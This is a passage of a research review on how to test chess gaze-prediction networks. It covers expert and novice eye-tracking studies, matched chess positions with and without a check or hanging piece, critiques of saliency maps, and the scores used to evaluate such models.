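In another experiment from 2001, by the same group that built the nine-square boards, experts (average rating 2238) and intermediates (1786) looked for White's best move. Sheridan and Reingold report that experts put a larger share of their fixations on relevant pieces, meaning those involved in the best move, and that this was already true of the first five fixations. But relevant pieces can differ from the others in ways unrelated to tactics. For instance, they may more often be queens or stand nearer the centre.

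Sheridan and Reingold designed their own experiment to remove such differences. They made two versions of each of eight problems, identical except that a bishop in one was a knight in the other. The swap put White's best move in a different part of the board. In the first version of one problem, the best move is to play a rook to a8, giving checkmate on the left side of the board. In the second version, it is to play a knight to f4, and the left side no longer matters. An international master who took no part in the experiment marked the relevant and irrelevant squares. Both regions were always near the edge of the board and never included the centre.

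The players were 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 24 novices, who were club players who had never entered a rated tournament. Each saw only one version of each problem and had up to three minutes to choose a move. Experts found the best move 93% of the time and novices 52%. Sheridan and Reingold analysed gaze only on problems that the player got right, which leaves about 126 trials by experts and 100 by novices.

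Over a whole trial, both experts and novices spent more time looking at the relevant region than at the irrelevant one, but early in the trial only experts favoured it. On their first visit to a region, experts made an average of 2.19 fixations if it was relevant and 1.39 if it was not. Novices made 2.05 and 1.98, which is no real difference. Over the first five fixations, experts favoured the relevant region more and more strongly, while novices did not favour it at all. Fixations on the first visit were about equally long in all cases, so experts' first visits to the relevant region lasted longer because they made more fixations.

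This is the best evidence that players' gaze follows the tactics on the board and not just its appearance. The rule "look at the pieces" gives the same map for both versions of a problem, because the same squares are occupied. A rule that predicts more gaze on knights than on bishops changes the map only on the square where the piece was swapped. Neither rule can move the predicted gaze from one side of the board to the other. If a gaze model's map for these sixteen boards switched sides as the players' gaze did, the model would have to be using some relation between the pieces.

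However, the experiment doesn't show which relation, because the analysis averages over eight problems that included checkmates, wins of material and defensive moves. The whole-trial results also have a simpler explanation than the early ones: players who have found a good move keep looking at it while they make sure it works. Those looks show which move the player was considering, but not necessarily that a threat first attracted the player's eyes.

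### Programs that imitate players

PERCEIVER and a later program, CHREST, imitate how people look at a chessboard. Michael Barenfeld and Herbert Simon wrote PERCEIVER in the late 1960s. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Michael Barenfeld* page, PERCEIVER took its routines for detecting attack and defence from an earlier program, MATER, and simulated five seconds of an expert's gaze.

A small gaze record inspired this line of work. *Eye Movements* recounts how two Russian psychologists recorded an expert's gaze as he looked for the best move. In the first five seconds he made about 20 fixations, mostly on important pieces and seldom on empty squares. His eyes often jumped between pieces when one attacked or defended the other, for example from a pawn to a knight that attacked it.

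PERCEIVER produced similar jumps, which makes it plausible that experts follow relations of attack and defence too. But pieces that stand close together often attack or defend each other anyway, so a program that only jumped to nearby pieces would also produce many such jumps. We would need to know how many before concluding that the relations guided the expert's eyes. The expert also rarely looked at empty squares, whereas experts in the later experiments often looked between pieces.

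CHREST, a general model of human memory and attention, relies more on learning. It stores chunks, which are groups of pieces on particular squares, and uses them to choose where its simulated eye goes next. It also has built-in rules of thumb, such as looking at the centre of the board and following a piece's possible move. *Checking Chess Checks with Chunks* (Smith, Gobet and Lane, 2009) tested whether CHREST could reproduce how quickly people detect a check when the board holds only a white king and one black piece. The human times came from an earlier experiment with eight players, ranging from beginners to a grandmaster. The grandmaster took about a third as long as the beginners.

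Smith and colleagues gave CHREST two ways to detect a check. If the king and the other piece match a stored chunk, CHREST takes 10 milliseconds to determine whether the chunk contains a check. Otherwise, it simulates imagining the piece moving to the king, and then the king moving to the piece. Each imagined move takes 100 milliseconds to start, plus 50 milliseconds per square for experts or 100 for novices. With a rook four squares from the king, the novice version needs 500 milliseconds in each direction.

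To represent players of different strengths, Smith and colleagues trained versions of CHREST with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chunks. With CHREST's usual rules for moving its eye, the times fell from 1,705 milliseconds for the smallest memory to 1,068 for the largest, which was too slow to match the strong players. They then simplified the rules so that the eye went directly to a piece and made at most two fixations. The times then ranged from 1,320 to 606 milliseconds, within 200 milliseconds of the human times.

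We can't learn where people look from these results, because the human experiment measured only response times. The two sets of rules produce quite different eye movements, yet their response times correlate almost equally well with the human times (r² of 0.92 and 0.94). There are only four data points, so any version that gets faster as its memory grows would fit them well. Smith and colleagues suggest recording players' eye movements during this task.

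CHREST also shows that a program can detect checks by memorising examples. A king and one enemy queen, rook, bishop or knight can stand on the board in 16,128 ways. The largest version of CHREST devoted a tenth of its memory, about 10,000 chunks, to boards of this kind, so it could have stored well over half of them. For a stored board, it looks up whether there is a check without working out any line of attack. A trained gaze model might likewise memorise common arrangements of pieces, and its map would look right until it was tested on unusual ones.

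### What to expect from a gaze model

Suppose a white rook on e1 checks a black king on e8. The small-board experiments suggest that a beginner will look at the king and the rook in turn, while an expert may look somewhere between them. On a crowded board, the expert should also look at that area sooner than the beginner and spend less time on pieces unrelated to the check. These predictions come from group comparisons, so a researcher should record players on matched positions with and without the check before using the predictions to judge a model.

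Averaging over players of different strengths can hide the change completely. For example, beginners might give the king 10% of their gaze when it is safe and 14% when it is in check, while experts go from 10% to 6% because they look between the king and the rook instead. A map averaged over equal numbers of both would show 10% on the king in either case. A network trained on such maps would learn to predict the same amount of gaze on the king's square whether or not the king is in check, even though check changes where both groups look. The 2019 network's training maps averaged all the players in this way. Separate maps for each level of strength would avoid the problem if each group were large enough, but four or five experts are too few.

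Averaging over time has a similar effect. Experts in the bishop-to-knight experiment took about 29 seconds per problem. If their fixations lasted about 274 milliseconds, as experts' did on the nine-square boards, they made roughly a hundred fixations per problem, two of them during the first visit to the relevant region. Separate maps for the first few seconds would preserve the early difference between experts and novices, which a map of the whole trial hides. Mapping solved and unsolved problems separately would also help, since Sukhorukov and colleagues found that gaze differs enough between them to predict which problems a player will solve.

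Where players look depends just as much on their task. A player counting all the pieces has to look everywhere, but a player counting threats on the same board does not. A model that receives only a picture must output the same map for both, so at best it can predict gaze for the kind of task it was trained on. In all the check experiments above, the experimenters asked players to look for checks, so the results may not apply when a check appears while someone is choosing a move or just looking at the board. A model trained on mating problems needs to be compared with gaze recordings of people solving mating problems, or something close to them.

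Finally, researchers need to measure gaze on the squares between pieces. If they count gaze only on the king and the rook, an expert who looks at e5, between them, will seem to have ignored the check. The region to measure depends on the attacker, because a knight doesn't attack along a line. The midpoint between a king on g1 and a knight on e2 lies on the border between f1 and f2, and neither square is part of the attack. The eye tracker must also be accurate enough to tell neighbouring squares apart. Sheridan and Reingold's was, with squares 3.4 degrees wide and an error below half a degree. In the piece-counting experiment, the squares were 1.65 degrees wide and the error was up to one degree, so a look at one square could easily be recorded as a look at the next.

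Gaze is also harder to interpret when a long check passes through the middle of the board, because people tend to look there anyway. The midpoint between a rook on e1 and a king on e8 is almost exactly the centre of the board. With the rook on h1 and the king on h8, the midpoint is at the edge, where extra gaze would be much easier to attribute to the check.

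## Constructing positions that differ only in the tactic

The most direct way to test whether a network responds to a tactic is to compare its maps for positions with and without the tactic. Research on networks that play video games has mostly skipped this step. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers for claims based on importance maps and found 46 such claims, all about agents playing Atari games. Every claim assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental support. In one experiment, researchers added a pellet beside the path an agent usually took in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent ignored it and repeated its usual moves, so it had probably memorised a route.

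Le Louedec and colleagues made a similar leap when they inferred from four gaze maps that relationships between pieces influence their model.

### Claims that can fail

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating a claim about an importance map in three parts: what is bright, what the agent has learned to recognise, and what it does as a result. Their main example is Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap through the wall of bricks, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top layers. Importance maps for a trained agent are bright around the tunnel. In the three-part form, the popular explanation is that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, the bright area should move with the tunnel.

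A gaze model's map might be bright at the black king because the network has learned to detect attacks on the king. If so, the brightness should fall when the attack ends, even if the king stays where it is, and rise again when a different piece attacks from another direction.

Atrey and colleagues tested such claims by changing the state of the game. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Most importance maps come from changing pixels, for example by blurring a small area. This produces pictures that the game could never show, and a network's response to them may mean little. Chess needs no special software for changing the state, because a position is just a list of pieces on squares, which a program can edit before redrawing the board.

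In Breakout, shifting the bricks sideways moves the tunnel without changing its shape. The tunnel became dimmer on the map when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, but moving it and the ball to the far left as well still didn't make the map a mirror image of the original. The tunnel's brightness depended on its position, so it is not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

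In their results for Amidar, a maze game with enemies to avoid, importance maps made by blurring were brighter on each of the five enemies when it was closer to the player (correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 in 1,000 frames of ordinary play). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, only one of the five correlations was still significant, and it was weak (−0.13). The second test used smaller samples, so it could have missed a weak effect. Even so, watching ordinary play alone would have made researchers much too confident that the agent keeps track of nearby enemies.

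Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Distortion** changes the pixels but not the game, such as blurring the square under a king.
- **A semantics-preserving change** alters the game but keeps the concept under test. Mirroring a board that contains a check is an example, because the mirrored board still contains a check.
- **A fat-hand change** alters the concept and disturbs other relevant things along with it.

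Any edit that removes a tactic also changes other features of the position. For example, taking a checking bishop off the board also removes its other attacks. Two-by-two sets of positions let us subtract these side effects.

### Relations that gaze models for photographs miss

Researchers have already run tests of this kind on gaze models for photographs, and the models did badly.

Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues (2020), in *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?*, drew 2,514 pictures of a seven-by-seven grid in which one item differs from the rest in colour, orientation or size. Being the odd one out is a relation, like being in check, because a red bar stands out among blue bars but not among other red ones. The researchers tested 20 models, eight of them deep networks. They took the brightest spot of each map a model produced as the first fixation, blanked out a small circle around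 it, and repeated this with the next brightest spot until they reached the odd item or the limit on fixations. With 25 fixations, enough to examine half of the grid, most models missed more than half of the odd items. Maps made from human fixations on 51 similar pictures led to the odd item 98% of the time, after 13 fixations on average.

Adding odd-one-out pictures to the training data of two of the networks hardly helped. With up to 100 fixations, one network found 46% of the odd items before the extra training and 44% after, and the other went from 68% to 65%.

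The features these networks start from don't seem to be the problem. *DeepRare* (Kong, Mancas and colleagues, 2021) found 89% of the odd items with a program that never trains on gaze. The program takes features from VGG16, the same encoder that the 2019 chess model uses, and brightens the places where a feature has a rare value for that picture. An encoder trained to recognise objects therefore contains enough information to find the odd item, but training on gaze doesn't seem to teach networks to use it. We can't assume the same for check, which is harder to compute than rarity, but this result is a reason to test a gaze model's output and its internal features separately.

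Newer models trained on gaze do not seem to have been tested on these grids. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) used the grids to test models that answer questions about pictures, but asked them to name the odd feature, not to predict gaze. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, scored 89 out of 100 on the grids and 48 on photographs containing an odd object.

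A second kind of test swaps one object in a scene for another that doesn't belong there. *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of 36 indoor scenes, each in two versions. In one pair, a flip-flop replaces a hairbrush on a bathroom sink. As in a two-by-two set, each object appears in one scene where it belongs and in another where it doesn't, so an eye-catching object affects both sides of the comparison.

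Twenty people looked at each photograph for seven seconds, and they looked more at objects that were out of place (p < 0.001). *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same recordings, reports that viewers also reached those objects about one fixation sooner. The gaze model DeepGaze II predicted gaze on the ordinary scenes better than any other method in the comparison, with a median correlation of 0.83. But the amount of gaze it predicted on an object did not change when the object was out of place (p = 1.0). So a gaze model can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still miss a relation that changes where people look.

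Two later tests had similar results. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025), in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, made 18 pairs of photographs in which a small change, such as moving one object, changes the scene's meaning. People's gaze differed between the two photographs in a pair much more than DeepGaze II predicted. *Processing of Scene-Grammar Inconsistencies in Children with Developmental Language Disorder* (2025) ran the newer DeepGaze IIE on 45 images from the scene collection Pedziwiatr and colleagues used, and found no significant difference between its predictions for objects that belonged in the scene and objects that did not (p = 0.48). This is weaker evidence because the researchers ran the model only to check their images. Gaze models that draw on language models might do better, but none of these tests included one.

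We know that the models' unchanged maps were errors in both the object swaps and the altered pairs because researchers recorded where people looked in the same pictures. Matched chess positions also need recordings of players, so that we can tell whether an unchanged map is an error.

### A set for check

Black is to move in every position in this set. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and either a bishop or a knight on b5. Black has pawns on f7, g7 and h7 and a king on either e8 or f8. The last column of the table gives each board in FEN, the standard notation that chess programs read. FEN lists the rows from the top, with capitals for white pieces, small letters for black ones and digits for runs of empty squares.

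| Piece on b5 | Black king | Check? | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | e8 | Yes | `4k3/5ppp/8/1B6/8/8/5PPP/6K1` |
| Knight | e8 | No | `4k3/5ppp/8/1N6/8/8/5PPP/6K1` |
| Bishop | f8 | No | `5k2/5ppp/8/1B6/8/8/5PPP/6K1` |
| Knight | f8 | No | `5k2/5ppp/8/1N6/8/8/5PPP/6K1` |

A bishop on b5 checks a king on e8 because c6 and d7, the squares between them, are empty. Black can't take the bishop or block the check, so the king must move to d8, e7 or f8. A king on f8 is not in check from the bishop, because bishops stay on squares of one colour and b5 is light while f8 is dark. A knight on b5 attacks only a3, a7, c3, c7, d4 and d6, so it doesn't check a king on e8 or f8.

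Every board has nine pieces: five white and four black. The bishop appears on two boards and the knight on two, and the king stands on e8 twice and on f8 twice. If $G$ is the share of predicted gaze on the black king, the interaction is

$$(G_{\text{bishop, e8}} - G_{\text{knight, e8}}) - (G_{\text{bishop, f8}} - G_{\text{knight, f8}})$$

Suppose a model gives the king 12% of the gaze when it stands on e8 and 10% when it stands on f8, and adds one percentage point whenever White has a bishop. With and without the bishop, the values are 13 and 12 for e8, and 11 and 10 for f8, so the interaction is (13 − 12) − (11 − 10) = 0. If the model also adds four points for a check, which occurs only when the king is on e8 and White has the bishop, the 13 becomes 17 and the interaction is 4.

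One flaw in this set is that when the king is on e8, the knight can give check on its next move by going to c7 or d6. If players or a model respond to a check that is one move away, gaze on the king will be higher on this board too, and the interaction will be too small. Putting the bishop or knight on c6 instead fixes the problem. The bishop still checks a king on e8, through d7, and the knight can't check either king square on its next move. The piece is also closer to the king. By the earlier estimate, units in the 2019 network's encoder cover about three and a half squares in each direction, so short checks are the fairest to test first.

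Some simple rules could still produce an interaction without detecting check, and a few more sets can test for them:

- **Distance.** A king on e8 is closer to b5 than a king on f8 is, so a network might brighten kings that have a bishop nearby. With d8 in place of f8, the king that is not in check is the closer one.
- **A preference for bishops.** A network might have learned that a bishop together with a king on e8 often means trouble. On c7 the roles are reversed: a knight there checks a king on e8, and a bishop doesn't.
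- **Attacks in general.** A network might respond in the same way to any piece under attack. To test this, put the black king on g8 and a black knight on e8 or f8. The bishop on b5 then attacks the knight on e8, but there is no check on any of the boards. If the interaction on the black knight is as large as it was on the king, the network has probably learned about attacks and not about check in particular.

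Sheridan and Reingold also swapped a bishop for a knight, but they needed only two versions of each problem because they compared gaze on different sides of the board. We need all four boards because we measure the model's predicted gaze on the king, and this might depend on the type of the other piece for reasons unrelated to check.

### A set for a hanging piece

It is White's turn in all of these positions. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a rook on either d1 or c1. Black has a king on g8, a rook on f8, a knight on d5, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a fourth pawn on either e7 or e6.

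| White rook | Black pawn | Knight on d5 | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | e7 | Attacked, no defender: hanging | `5rk1/4pppp/8/3n4/8/8/5PPP/3R2K1` |
| d1 | e6 | Attacked, with a defender | `5rk1/5ppp/4p3/3n4/8/8/5PPP/3R2K1` |
| c1 | e7 | Not attacked, no defender | `5rk1/4pppp/8/3n4/8/8/5PPP/2R3K1` |
| c1 | e6 | Not attacked, with a defender | `5rk1/5ppp/4p3/3n4/8/8/5PPP/2R3K1` |

From d1, the rook can move through d2, d3 and d4 to take the knight on d5. Black pawns capture diagonally down the board, so a pawn on e7 guards d6 and f6, and a pawn on e6 guards d5 and f5. No other black piece guards d5. White wins a knight for nothing if the pawn is on e7, but if it is on e6, the pawn takes the rook and White has lost a rook for a knight. A rook on c1 attacks along the c-column and the first row, so it doesn't attack d5.

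All four boards have the same twelve pieces, five white and seven black, and differ only in where the rook and one pawn stand. The rook and the pawn each move by only one square, which keeps changes in their distance from the centre small. The interaction is the effect of the rook's attack on the gaze predicted for an undefended knight, minus the same effect for a defended knight. The interaction is zero for a model that predicts the same amount of extra gaze on every attacked piece, and also for one that predicts extra gaze on a knight with a pawn beside it.

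We can't be sure whether players will look longer at an undefended knight or a defended one. They might look longer at the undefended knight because they can take it without losing a piece. But they might also see at once that it is undefended and spend more time on the defended knight, working out whether the exchange is worthwhile. Only recordings of players can settle this. A model that has learned from gaze should predict longer looks at whichever knight the players look at longer.

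The black rook on f8 takes no part in the tactic, but it guards c8. Without it, a white rook on c1 could move to c8 and give checkmate along the top row, because Black's own pawns would block the king's escape and the knight couldn't capture the rook or block the check.

The mate can distort the interaction even though it appears on both boards with the rook on c1 and we subtract one from the other. The subtraction cancels the mate's influence only if moving the pawn has the same effect with a mate on the board as without one. Players who see a mate may hardly look at the knight, wherever the pawn is. The two boards with the rook on c1 would then give equal values, and the interaction would be just the difference between the two boards with the rook on d1. That difference includes the plain effect of having a pawn next to the knight, which the set was supposed to remove.

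The rook on d1 is four squares from the knight, which may be too far for the 2019 network. Using d2 and c2 shortens the distance to three without changing anything in the table. Using d3 and c3 would not work, because the knight on d5 attacks c3.

### From two sets to a test

A network could pass or fail on one set of positions by chance, so a test needs many sets. A program can generate them from patterns like these two by moving the pieces and changing their types, and then discard the bad ones.

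The program should list the checks, hanging pieces and all other attacks on all four boards in a set, and keep the set only if exactly one board has the tactic. It should also list the checks that either side could give on its next move, since that would have revealed the flaw in the knight on b5.

A chess engine can then look for tactics that the labels miss, such as the mate on c8. The gap between the engine's best and second-best moves is more useful than its overall evaluation, which will favor White on all four boards in the check set because White is a bishop or a knight ahead on each. On the board with the hanging knight, taking it should beat every other move by roughly the value of a knight, and on the other three boards no move should win material or force mate. On boards without a check, the engine should also pass the turn to look for threats by the side that isn't to move.

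A gaze model may respond differently to checks in different parts of the board, as the Breakout agent did to the tunnel. Shifting the check pattern one column to the right puts the bishop or knight on c5 and the black king on f8 or g8, and again only one combination gives check. If the interaction appears on e8 but not on f8 or elsewhere, the network has probably learned something about one familiar arrangement. This is a risk with b5 because bishop checks from there are common in openings.

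**Blocked lines.** A network might encode that a bishop and a king share a diagonal without encoding whether anything stands between them. A test for this can keep the black king on e8 and move Black's h7 pawn to d7, where it blocks the bishop on b5. The four boards combine a bishop or a knight on b5 with a pawn on h7 or d7, and only the bishop with the pawn on h7 gives check. When the pawn on d7 blocks the bishop, it is pinned, so it can't leave the diagonal without exposing the king. This side effect is hard to avoid because a single black blocker is always pinned, and a white one can usually step aside and uncover a check. Two black blockers would remove the pin. A program could make sets with one blocker and sets with two to see whether the pin makes a difference.

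Reflecting a board from left to right keeps every attack and every defence. In the check set, the mirrored bishop is on g5 and the black king is on d8, still in check. Apart from castling, the rules are the same on both sides of the board, so a network that detects check should show the same interaction on the mirrored set. A program should mirror the list of pieces and redraw the board instead of flipping the picture, because in a flipped picture the knights face the other way and the bottom right corner is dark instead of light.

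However, mirrored middlegames can look strange, because players usually castle towards White's right and mirroring puts the kings in unfamiliar places. If the interaction shrinks on mirrored boards, this could be because the network never learned the general rule, or because it predicts gaze poorly on unfamiliar boards. Players' gaze may not be symmetrical either, so researchers should also record it on mirrored boards before treating every asymmetry in the model as an error.

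Flipping the rows and exchanging white and black preserves every relation between the pieces. Flipping the rows alone would not, because pawns move in only one direction. After the swap, the check set has a black bishop on b4 and a white king on e1, with White to move. This is a less demanding test than mirroring because it preserves the usual castled positions. It is even less demanding for the 2019 network, which trained on colour-swapped boards.

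The training data of the network under test should include none of these boards, because the network could otherwise reproduce their gaze maps from memory. Mirrored copies, colour-swapped copies and crops of the boards should be left out too. All four boards of a set should be kept together, so that the network can't learn from three of them what to expect on the fourth. If a researcher tests whether extra training teaches a network about checks, as Kotseruba and colleagues tried with odd-one-out items, the training and test sets should use different squares and attacking pieces.

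It also helps to finalize the sets of positions before looking at any maps. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to keep the positions on which the model does well and find fault with the others.

Each player should see only one board from each set, as in the bishop-to-knight experiment, because someone who has just found a check on one board will look for it on the next. Pedziwiatr and colleagues showed both versions of each scene to every viewer, and they acknowledge that this could have reduced the effect. With four boards in a set, the researcher can split the players into four groups and show each group a different board from each set. The researcher should also tell players whose turn it is.

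### Sparse boards and crowded boards

The two worked sets have nine and twelve pieces, few enough to check every attack by hand. But most boards in the 2019 network's game data came from openings, with nearly all of the 32 pieces still in place. On a nearly empty board, the network may behave oddly, in ways that have little to do with how it treats ordinary positions. Atrey and colleagues raise this worry about blurred pictures. It is milder here because a sparse board is legal, but it still applies because the network's data contains few such boards.

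A program could instead build the sets from ordinary middlegames. It could search recorded games for positions in which a bishop gives check, then make the other three boards by swapping the bishop for a knight, moving the king one square, and doing both. Most of the resulting sets would fail the tests described above, because each edit on a crowded board changes many relations. For example, if Black still has a pawn on c7 and a rook on a8, a white knight on b5 attacks the pawn, and capturing it would attack both the king on e8 and the rook. Unless something defends c7, the board that was supposed to have no tactic contains a serious threat. But recorded games are plentiful, so the program can reject nearly every position it finds and still produce enough sets.

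The photograph studies suggest that results on simple pictures don't carry over to realistic ones. SAM-ResNet, one of the networks that Kotseruba and colleagues tested, was the best of the 20 at making the odd object stand out in real photographs but second to last at finding odd items in the drawn grids. They suggest that it had learned a strong bias towards the centre, which helps with photographs but not with grids, where the odd item can be anywhere. GPT-4o, by contrast, did much better on the grids than on the photographs in tests by Dahou and colleagues.

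On sparse boards, a flaw in the pattern repeats in every copy, so making more sets would not help. If nobody noticed, the knight on b5 would be one move from giving check in every set. In sets taken from real games, the unwanted relations differ from one set to the next, so many should average out over a large number of sets. Some won't, because bishops and kings tend to stand on the same squares in many games.

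A claim about how a model predicts gaze in ordinary chess should therefore rest mainly on the crowded boards. Sparse boards are better for working out why a model passes or fails. Success on them is informative because few other cues are available, but failure is informative only if the map is otherwise sensible, for example brighter on pieces than on empty squares. If a model passes on sparse boards and fails on crowded ones, a researcher can start from the nine-piece set and add a few pieces at a time, using the same ones on all four boards and keeping them off the bishop's diagonal. If the interaction fades gradually as pieces are added, the other pieces are probably drawing predicted gaze away. If it disappears when one particular piece is added, the next step is to examine that piece's effect.

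## Measuring the effect and ruling out piece count, board centre and other simple cues

Even with matched positions, a researcher has to turn a model's maps into numbers and check whether those numbers reflect a tactic or a simpler cue. Papers on gaze models usually score how closely a predicted map matches measured gaze over the whole image. A model can do well on most of these scores just by predicting that people look at the centre.

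### Scores for a whole map

In the formulas below, $P_i$ is the predicted brightness of pixel $i$ and $Q_i$ is the value of the measured gaze map at that pixel. A map's mean and standard deviation over its $n$ pixels are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The $N$ fixations fall on pixels $f_1, \dots, f_N$.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (P_i-\mu_P)(Q_i-\mu_Q)\,/\,(\sigma_P\sigma_Q)$ | 1 if the maps match apart from brightness and contrast, 0 if they are unrelated |
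| Similarity | $\sum_i \min(P_i, Q_i)$, with each map scaled to sum to 1 | The overlap of the two maps, from 0 to 1 |
| Normalised scanpath saliency (scanpath score) | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (P_{f_k}-\mu_P)/\sigma_P$ | How many standard deviations brighter than average the map is where people looked |
| Area under the curve | $\Pr(P_{\text{fixated}} > P_{\text{other}})$, counting ties as half | The chance that a fixated pixel is brighter than a randomly chosen other pixel |
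| Information gain | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (\log_2 P_{f_k} - \log_2 B_{f_k})$, with $P$ and $B$ scaled to sum to 1 | How much better the model predicts fixations than a baseline map $B$, in bits per fixation |

For example, if a model puts 8% of its predicted gaze on a king's square and the baseline puts 4% there, each fixation on that square counts as a gain of one bit.

To see how far a preference for the centre can take a model, we can look at photographs. Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, in *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, score gaze models on several collections, including MIT300, with 300 photographs and 39 viewers, and CAT2000, with 2,000 test pictures and 24 viewers for each. Their centre-only map for a picture is an average of the fixations on all the other pictures, so it contains nothing about the picture itself. The table gives its scores from MIT/Tuebingen Saliency Benchmark's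 *Leaderboard MIT300* and MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000*. The scores for a blank map come from Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*

| Score | Blank map, MIT300 | Centre-only map, MIT300 | Centre-only map, CAT2000 | Best model, MIT300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation | 0 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
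| Similarity | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Scanpath score | 0 | 1.10 | 2.09 | 2.74 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

All five scores are higher for the centre-only map than for a blank map, although neither map contains information about the picture. Information gain is zero for the centre-only map because that map is the baseline, so a model scores above zero only if it predicts fixations better than a preference for the centre does. A variant called shuffled area under the curve compares fixated pixels with pixels that people fixated in other pictures, which are also mostly central. Bylinskii and colleagues report 0.51 for a centre-only map on this variant, about the same as for a blank map. But they point out that it gives lower scores to models that include a centre preference, even though people do tend to look at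 the centre.

Another drawback of area under the curve for our purpose is that it depends only on how the pixels rank by brightness. If the king's square is already the brightest on the board, a check that raises its share of predicted gaze from 12% to 17% may not change the score.

The form of a model's map also affects its score. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) shows that no single map does best on every score, even if we know exactly how likely people are to look at each pixel. The map of those probabilities is best for information gain and the scanpath score. For correlation, the best map is approximately the same one blurred as much as the measured gaze map. On CAT2000, an early model called DeepGaze I does slightly better than the centre-only map on area under the curve (0.852 against 0.845), but worse on correlation (0.74 against 0.78) and information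 gain (−0.15 bits).

### The 2019 model's scores

Le Louedec and colleagues give the following averages for the five versions of their chess model. They calculated area under the curve in two ways, named after Judd and Borji.

| Version | First trained on | Then trained on | Correlation | Similarity | Scanpath score | Area (Judd) | Area (Borji) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Games | Mating problems | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
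| V2 | Photographs | Mating problems | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| V3 | Games | Mating problems with crops and swaps | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| V4 | Photographs | Mating problems with crops and swaps | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| V5 | Neither | Unclear | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The paper calls the correlations promising but compares the scores only with chance. It includes no baseline map, so we can't tell whether any version predicts players' gaze better than a bright spot in the middle of the board would.

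The chess model adapts a design by Wang and Shen, whose own network has a correlation of 0.66 on MIT300, where a centre-only map has 0.45, and 0.54 on CAT2000, where a centre-only map has 0.78. The correlations in the chess table also range from 0.54 to 0.66. A correlation in that range could mean that the chess model has learned a lot about chess positions or that it is worse than a fixed map. Le Louedec and colleagues could have settled this by averaging the players' maps for the training problems and scoring that average on the problems they held out.

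The photographs for V2 and V4 came from CAT2000, where gaze is unusually central. On CAT2000, even a map made from other viewers' fixations on the same picture gains only 0.47 bits over the centre-only map, compared with 1.32 bits on MIT300. Training on CAT2000 is therefore likely to teach a network to prefer the centre.

The paper is also inconsistent about the training behind these scores. Its table of training conditions lists V5 as trained on the enlarged set of mating problems, with the crops and colour swaps, but the text describes V5 as having neither earlier training nor the enlarged set. If the text is right, V5 differs from V3 and V4 in both earlier training and training set, so we can't attribute the improvement to the earlier training.

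Le Louedec and colleagues also describe two ways of testing. In the text, they train on nine problems and test on the two hardest, but in the caption of the score table they mention six-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the eleven problems into six groups and testing on each group in turn with a network trained on the others. That would take six networks for each version, and they don't explain which of them produced the maps for the four constructed boards. Either way, the ranking of the versions is not reliable, because the standard deviations of the correlations run from 0.03 to 0.10 and the best and worst versions differ by only 0.12.

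The scanpath scores are surprisingly low for these correlations. If fixations are distributed as in the measured gaze map, the two scores are related by

$$\text{scanpath score} \approx \text{correlation} \times \frac{\sigma_Q}{\mu_Q}$$

On MIT300, the centre-only map's scores give a ratio $\sigma_Q/\mu_Q$ of about 2.5. The chess scores give 0.33 to 0.42, which would mean that players spread their gaze almost evenly over the board. A blank map would then have a similarity of at least 0.79, higher than any of the five versions, and the players' maps in the paper have distinct bright areas on particular pieces. It seems likelier that Le Louedec and colleagues calculated the scanpath score in some non-standard way. The two columns for area under the curve also differ more than they should, because Borji's method approximates Judd's and Bylinskii and colleagues found that the two usually give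 similar results. It would be unwise to compare any of these numbers closely with those for photographs.

### What a good overall score can hide

The best gaze model for photographs on MIT300, DeepGaze MSDB, predicts where a new viewer will look almost as well as other people's fixations on the same photograph do. It gains 1.25 bits over the centre-only map, compared with 1.32 bits for other people's fixations.

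Newer models also predict the order of fixations. In *DeepGaze3.5-VL*, Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to output a person's fixations as coordinates. The resulting model gains 2.18 bits on MIT1003, another collection of photographs, while an earlier model, DeepGaze III, gains 1.49 even with a larger picture encoder. These figures are not comparable with those for MIT300, because both models use the viewer's earlier fixations to predict the next one. Across nine models from four families, those that did better on a general test of picture and text understanding also predicted gaze better (a rank correlation of 0.93).

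A model of this kind might suit chess better than the 2019 network because the researcher can describe the task and the viewer in words. The description could include whose turn it is and how strong the player is, which a picture of the board doesn't show. But Agrawal and colleagues tested their model on general image collections, not on chess positions.

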